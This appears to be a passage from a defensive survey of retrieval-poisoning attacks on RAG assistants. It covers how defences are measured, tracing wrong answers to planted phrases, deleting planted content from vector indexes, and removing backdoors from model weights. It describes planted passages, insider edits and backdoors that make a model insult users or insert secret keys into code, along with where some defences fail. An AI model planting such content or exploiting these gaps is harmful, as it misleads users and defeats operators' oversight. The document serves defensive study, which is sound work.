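Most of these defences are judged by how far they reduce the attack success rate. Dahal and Xiong argue that this can hide errors the defence itself introduces. They recorded four answers to each question: with and without planted text, and with and without the defence. This let them count how many answers the defence fixed and how many it spoiled:

net reduction = answers fixed − answers spoiled

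TrustRAG filters suspicious retrieved passages and then has the model resolve any remaining contradictions. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question and Llama-3-8B as the generator, 60 of 100 answers contained the attacker's claim when no defense was used. TrustRAG removed the claim from 20 of those answers, but the claim appeared in 20 others that had been free of it, so the total was still 60. Counting only the removals would suggest that TrustRAG had stopped a third of the successful attacks.

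When the researchers read these 40 answers, they found that the usual way of counting had misclassified some of them. It counts any answer containing the attacker's words as wrong, even one that mentions the eight-week figure only to reject it. Of the 20 apparent successes, 16 were real, compared with only 6 of the 20 apparent new errors. TrustRAG therefore helped on balance, but it also made the model accept a false claim on 6 questions where it hadn't before.

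The choice of measure can even change which defence looks best. The next table shows results for 100 Natural Questions with one planted passage each. The last column counts only answers that the judge classified as endorsing the attacker's claim.

| Defence | Answer contains the claim | Answer endorses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Prompt advising caution | 70 | 55 |
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
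| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

KeywordAgg does slightly better in the first column, and TrustRAG does clearly better in the second. The cautious prompt worsened results on both measures. On HotpotQA, it raised endorsement from 35 to 61 answers. Llama-3-8B's small size may be why the prompt didn't help, as with Mistral-7B in the DenialRAG tests.

Comparing each result with the system's normal error rate can still make a defence look more effective than it is. On HotpotQA, planting text raised the share of answers containing the attacker's claim from 17% to 60% without a defence, an increase of 43 points. With TrustRAG, the share rose from 29% to 60%, an increase of 31 points. The increase was smaller only because, with TrustRAG, the claim appeared more often even when no text was planted.

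A defence can also score well by giving vague answers. On clean questions, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct in 147 of 200 cases on HotpotQA and 139 of 200 on Natural Questions, so it is unclear how much usefulness TrustRAG gives up for its low endorsement rate. The researchers tested adapted versions of the defences on small samples, which makes the exact rankings uncertain, but their argument for reporting spoiled answers and clean accuracy doesn't depend on those rankings.

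### Tracing a wrong answer to a phrase

When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator can look for the text that caused it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a tool designed to find the exact phrase. It requires a log of the question, the passages the model received, and the answer.

Suppose the assistant wrongly told the employee that she gets eight weeks of leave. RAGCharacter finds the highest-ranked passage containing "eight weeks", hides those words and queries the model again. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the tool hides up to five passages, one at a time, and selects the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most. It does the same with sentences in that passage, then with phrases, and finally shortens the phrase as long as hiding it still changes the answer. If the wrong answer persists, the tool repeats the search, up to a total of three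 rounds.

Cui and Liu tested the method with five attacks and six models. The table gives the share of characters marked by the method that weren't part of the planted claim. It also gives results for three older methods, which the researchers adapted to mark phrases. The averages for the older methods cover only four of the six models.

| Collection | RAGCharacter | Adapted older methods |
|---|---|---|
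| Natural Questions | 0–13% | 15–71% |
| MS-MARCO | 0–23% | 11–81% |

These results probably make the problem look easier than it is. The researchers calculated them from the phrase that RAGCharacter finds by searching for the wrong answer, not the one it finds by hiding text and repeating the question. The scores therefore depend heavily on the wrong answer appearing word for word in the planted passage. In an attack like InceptionRAG, which splits the false claim between two passages, the tool might mark the Hamburg office's figure and miss the sentence that applies it to head office. Cui and Liu acknowledge that evidence spread over several passages is still a problem.

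Refusals are also hard to trace because they contain no false claim to search for. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the attacked questions, which protected users from the false claims but left RAGCharacter few false answers to trace.

Even a perfect trace shows only which text led to the answer. A tracing tool would flag outdated text from last year's handbook the same way it flags planted text, so someone would still have to find out which it was.

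### What each attacker leaves behind

The detectors described so far examine text, rankings and answers, but not who added each document, which is sometimes a better clue.

| Who changed the system | What the text may show | What the logs may show | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, through a web page or e-mail | A new passage that repeats the question, gives an instruction or attacks other sources | The page's address or the sender; otherwise a routine ingestion | Screening on arrival |
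| Thief with a stolen login | A new passage, or a change to a genuine page | A login from an unusual place or device; many edits in a short time | Login monitoring, then a review of that account's edits |
| Insider | A small change to a genuine page | An ordinary edit under the person's own name | A colleague who knows the subject, or a second source |
| Poisoner of training data | Nothing in the index | Possibly a record of where the training data came from | Tests of the model, though a backdoor stays silent without its trigger |

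An outsider has to write text that outranks the existing documents, which often makes it look unusual, but an insider can change one number on the official page, such as sixteen to eight, and leave everything else alone. TriShieldRAG's trust score would never remove that page, because a trusted source label alone adds 0.45 points and the cut-off is 0.35. Detectors that compare embeddings would also miss the edit.

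Text planted with stolen credentials can look as ordinary as an insider's, but an unusual login gives the operator a place to start looking. A stolen token may involve no new login, however, and intruders often go unnoticed for weeks. If the operator does identify the account, it has far fewer documents to check. If the account changed 40 documents, a reviewer could read them all in 80 minutes at the earlier pace, whereas screening the whole index would produce 10,000 false alarms. An insider's logins look normal, so the search usually can't start until somebody notices a wrong answer.

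## Removing planted content and how long its effects last

An operator who finds a planted document can usually delete its index entry in seconds, but by then the document's claim may have spread to other places, including some the operator doesn't control.

### The copies a planted document leaves

Suppose a page that falsely lists parental leave as eight weeks has been in a company's shared files for a month. The table shows where the claim may be by now.

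| Copy | What deleting it does | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Source page or file | Prevents new copies, but leaves the existing ones | The file's owner; for a public page, the author or the site |
| Crawler's or search service's cache | Stops the service from using the old text | The service; everyone else has to ask or wait |
| Text pieces in the index | Keeps the text from the generator | Index administrators and the ingestion account |
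| Embeddings | Stops the retriever from finding the pieces | The same people, though full removal may need a rebuild |
| Cached answers | Makes the system answer afresh | The assistant's operator |
| Summaries and memos based on it | Removes the claim from documents that look independent | Each document's owner |
| Assistant memory | Stops the claim from returning in later conversations | The user, and sometimes an administrator |
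| Model weights | No direct deletion is possible; someone has to retrain or alter the model | Whoever holds the weights |

Some of these copies are made from others, so their lifetimes can add up. Suppose the index refreshes every night and the assistant reuses a cached answer for seven days. If someone deletes the source page just after a refresh, the index keeps the old text for almost another day. An answer cached at the end of that day lasts seven more, so employees could still read "eight weeks" nearly eight days after the page was deleted. A search service adds its own delay, as when Doubao kept citing deleted articles. If an employee saves the answer in a memo and the system indexes the memo, as could happen in the ConfusedPilot attack, there is no fixed limit on how long the planted content lasts.

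### Entries that come back

If an administrator deletes a planted file's index entry but leaves the file in the shared folder, the next synchronisation may restore the entry. Suppose she deletes the entry at 3 p.m. and the connector synchronises at midnight. Because the file has no index entry, the connector treats it as new and adds it again, nine hours after the deletion.

She should therefore remove the source first, then the index entries, then any cached answers. If the source is a public page that she can't remove, she can exclude its address from ingestion. She could also block the text by its cryptographic fingerprint, but the attacker can change the fingerprint by changing one word. Blocking the page, sender or account would stop more planted text, but may also exclude honest material from the same source.

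If a connector checks only for new and changed files, deleting a planted file from the source leaves a copy in the index until an administrator removes it. Restoring the index from a backup can also bring back planted entries, unless the operator keeps a list of past deletions and reapplies it.

### How vector indexes delete

Comparing a question with every embedding in a large index would be slow, so vector databases usually search approximately. A common structure is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a layered graph that links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every embedding, while the upper layers contain few and allow long jumps. A search starts at the top layer, moves to neighbours closer to the question until it finds none closer, and then drops to the next layer.

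Searches in a graph-based index pass through some entries to reach others, so deleting one entry can cut the path to others. Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, distinguish three ways of deleting. Logical deletion marks the entry so that searches leave it out of their results. Physical deletion removes the entry and its links. Rebuilding makes a new graph from the remaining entries.

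Researchers repeatedly deleted and inserted entries in an HNSW index. Marking entries as deleted was the fastest method, but search accuracy fell with each round. With physical deletion, accuracy fell and then levelled off. Rebuilding the index kept accuracy high but took much more computing. In one test, the target was for the true nearest entry to appear among the ten results for 84% of queries. Physical deletion levelled off at about 82%, so they alternated marking with rebuilding, which almost met the target.

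*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports the opposite result for accuracy. Marking was more accurate than every other method, including periodic rebuilding, but searches eventually needed about three times as many distance calculations as with the paper's own method. The two studies may handle marked items differently during a search. In Yamashita and colleagues' version, the search collects its results and then drops the marked ones, which can leave too few results or none.

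An entry marked as deleted stays in the index file until something replaces it. *Curator* (2024), a paper on databases shared by several tenants, explains that HNSW may reuse the slot for a new entry, overwriting the old embedding. That could happen within hours in a busy index but might take years in one that rarely changes. Some systems instead remove marked entries in batches. *ANNLib* (2026) describes a software library that does this and reconnects the removed entries' neighbours.

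### Still readable on disk

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested whether someone with access to the raw index files could read deleted entries. They put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into each of three systems, deleted 500 and tried to extract the embeddings without using the database's normal interface.

| System | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
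| ChromaDB | All 500 deleted embeddings came out essentially unchanged | Direct |
| FAISS | All 5,000 embeddings came out | Direct, but the index type tested has no delete function |
| Weaviate | Disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after deletion | Indirect; the researchers could not extract any embeddings |

The ChromaDB result is the clearest. With FAISS, "deleted" can only mean that the surrounding application ignores an entry, so it is unsurprising that the embedding remained.

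The researchers then used Vec2Text to turn the embeddings back into words. Most of the exact wording was lost. The average score was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures the longest sequence of words shared with the original. But names and places sometimes survived. From 98 biographies of living people, the method recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of locations. Some of these could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers also picked 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered such details from nine of them.

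The inversion model was trained on text much like Wikipedia, which favoured the attack. On real intensive-care notes it scored only about 0.005, although further training on medical text raised the score to 0.23 on held-out notes. The researchers tested up to 100,000 records, far fewer than a large company may hold.

Rebuilding the index produces a clean file but doesn't affect backups or copies that a thief has already taken. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting deleted embeddings and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced recovery to zero. The method can't protect copies made before the encryption, and it fails if the key can be recovered. An ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave the key readable on disk.

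The risk that someone could recover deleted text from an old embedding matters less for planted text than for a patient's record, because the attacker wrote the planted text and gains nothing by recovering it. The old embedding may even help the defender, who can compare it with a suspect document to confirm that the document was once in the index.

### Still affecting answers

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a deleted document continues to influence searches, so it could do further harm. In an initial check of 270 trials across five systems, including ChromaDB, Pinecone and Milvus, no deleted record appeared among the top 40 results.

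They then measured how much deleting a record changed the search results in ChromaDB, using 500 invented patient records. The average embedding of the top five results moved by a median of 0.152 when they deleted the record ranked first, and by 0.041 when they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five. They interpret the difference as a trace that the deleted record left in the graph.

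The difference has a simpler explanation. Removing the first of five results brings in a replacement, which moves the average even if the graph holds no trace of the old record. If x is the deleted embedding and y its replacement, both of length 1, then

shift = ‖x − y‖ / 5 = √(2 − 2 cos(x, y)) / 5

A shift of 0.152 requires a cosine similarity of about 0.71 between the two records, which is common for records on similar subjects. The comparison record was outside the top five, so deleting it doesn't necessarily bring in a replacement.

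A rebuild test supports this reading. When Mukkuzhi and colleagues rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted record, the shift was still 0.152. They conclude that rebuilding cannot erase the trace, but an index built only from the surviving records never contained the deleted one, so the shift more likely reflects the record's absence. An experimental repair of the graph cut the shift to 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation because it would mean that the results barely changed when their top entry disappeared. The paper may have measured the shift differently in that test.

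The evidence that such traces change what a model writes is weaker still. The researchers call their tests of a model's answers exploratory, and they didn't compare the results with those from a database that had never held the record. The shift of 0.041 may be a better sign of a disturbed graph, since the record deleted in that case wasn't among the results.

*Ghost Vectors* more directly compares marking an entry as deleted with actually removing it. With 1,000 Wikipedia embeddings in FAISS, the two methods gave different results in 95% of cases. However, the test questions were very close to the deleted entries in embedding space, so a hidden entry may have taken a place in the results that another document would have filled.

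Suppose an attacker has filled all five search results for the parental-leave question, and the operator marks the five planted passages as deleted. If the search collects five results and only then drops the marked ones, the false answer is gone, but the generator receives nothing about leave, not even the handbook's policy. To fix this, the search has to continue until it finds five unmarked passages, or the operator has to remove the marked entries from the graph. An easy check is to repeat the original question after a deletion.

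### Removing a backdoor from a model's weights

The most dependable way to remove a backdoor is to train a new model without the poisoned data, but this is expensive and only works if the developer finds enough of it. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that any poisoned data left behind can bring the backdoor back. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor, so an attacker who planted 500 might succeed again even if the developer found half of them.

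Further fine-tuning on clean examples is much cheaper but unreliable. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, put six backdoors into each of two small models and compared ways of removing them. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret key into program code. The table shows how often the backdoors still worked, averaged over all six.

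| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 99.5% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| CROW, fine-tuning that keeps successive layers consistent | No | 5% | 63% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components | No | 38% | 28% |
| NEEDLE, a direct edit of the weights | Yes | 2% | 5% |

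Clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost completely and left others nearly untouched, with standard deviations above 40 points around the averages. CROW worked well on Gemma but reduced the model's performance on ordinary tests by about 15%, and harmful responses rose by 20 percentage points.

To remove a backdoor, NEEDLE compares the model's activations on prompts with and without the trigger. The average difference gives a direction that represents the backdoor, and the method edits the weights so that the chosen layers can no longer produce output in that direction. A simple version of this edit also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the two behaviours overlapped. Kim and colleagues therefore hold four refusal-related directions fixed. The method did worst on backdoors that cause refusals, which still worked up to 15.5% of the time on Qwen. Kim and colleagues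 inserted all the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to backdoors learned from poisoned pretraining data.

Defenders often don't know a backdoor's trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested an indirect method for such cases in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. (The paper's counts of the other outcomes add up to 44, which would make it 62%.) In 19 cases the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, so a defender who tries this should choose a harmless action.

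Training away the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. But when one repaired model's inner layers were examined, they still showed signs of detecting the old trigger.

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget particular examples. The usual technique, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by making the unwanted output less likely. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that this can fail in a text classifier because making the attacker's category less likely makes the others more likely, so the trigger may push texts into a different wrong category. A test that checks only for the attacker's original category would miss this.

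Chapagain and colleagues' alternative trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. In 30 of 45 combinations of model, data and attack, it came closest to the accuracy of a cleanly retrained model on triggered texts. In the worst case, its accuracy was 47%, compared with 78.5% for the cleanly retrained model. They tested only classification, and say that their method doesn't formally guarantee deletion.

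### Checking that a backdoor has gone

If the defender knows the trigger, testing is straightforward but never conclusive. Suppose the backdoor fires on none of n independent test prompts. The highest true rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly

3 / n

so 200 clean results are compatible with a backdoor that still works 1.5% of the time. They also say little about a reworded trigger. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, there is nothing to test directly. Huang and colleagues could measure their success only because they had planted the original backdoors themselves.

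Research on deleting ordinary training data also gives reason for caution, although it doesn't test backdoors. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which could not be guessed from the retrained ones, so the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

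Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) compared models after unlearning with models retrained without the data. None of the approximate methods it tested could do all three of the following: remove the signs of the data, limit the change to the intended target and keep the model useful. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) found that none of eleven existing methods combined good forgetting, preserved performance and resistance to privacy attacks with evidence that a user could check. Its own method adds such evidence after unlearning, but the evidence concerns data deletion and doesn't show that no unknown trigger remains.

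Removal can also give attackers a new way to compromise a model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes malicious deletion requests that make a model forget too much, weaken its refusals or activate a backdoor. A developer who accepts removal requests from strangers therefore has to check them as carefully as new training data.

If the poison entered during fine-tuning, a company that fine-tuned its own model can go back to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning with clean data. A company that rents a model can only switch to another version and wait for the developer to fix the problem. Blocking a known trigger in questions and retrieved documents helps in the meantime.

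### Recovery from each kind of attacker

After an outsider's attack, the operator has to delete the planted text and close the channel it came through. If the text came by e-mail, the operator has to search every mailbox for the same message, since the attacker may have sent it to many employees. Blocking the sender's address achieves little when a new address is free, so the operator may have to quarantine outside mail. If the text is on a public page, the operator can exclude the page from its own system but has to rely on the site to remove it and on search services to stop returning it.

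Revoking a stolen credential stops further changes but removes nothing the thief has already written. The company also has to cancel open sessions and any keys or accounts the thief created, then review every change since the earliest possible break-in, which may be weeks before the discovery. Suppose an editor's account changed 40 pages in that period. With version history, an administrator can restore all 40 to their earlier versions in minutes, and the editor can then identify her own changes and put them back. Without version history, someone has to reconstruct each page from backups or memory.

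An attacker with a stolen service account may have changed thousands of entries. If the original documents are intact, it is probably easier to rebuild the whole index from them than to look for individual changes. Rebuilding also replaces any embeddings the attacker altered without changing the text.

An insider's edits take longer to sort out because most of them may be honest, and the company can't rely on the insider to say which. It is also often unclear when the tampering began. Reviewing a year's 1,500 edits at two minutes each would take 50 hours. Undoing them all would be quicker but could restore old errors. If the insider had correctly updated parental leave from fourteen weeks to sixteen, for example, a full reversal would make that page wrong again. Reviewers can start with changes to figures, payment details, source labels and reading permissions, and compare them with a second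 source. Someone who knows the subject has to make the final decision.

To remove the effects of poisoned training data, a developer needs a record of which data went into each model and a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the poisoned data. Otherwise the developer may have to retrain from the beginning. It can withdraw a poisoned model from its own service but can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

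Source records shorten the search in all these cases. The system can store the source, version, time and responsible account with every piece of text, and attach the same references to cached answers, memories and generated summaries. One query then finds everything that came from the false leave page, including a summary that says "two months", which a search for "eight weeks" would miss. If the log also records who received each answer, the company can correct an employee who has already planned her leave around the false figure.

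These records are useful only if the attacker can't edit them and they last long enough. A company should therefore store them outside the index, under separate permissions, and keep them much longer than the usual 90 days.
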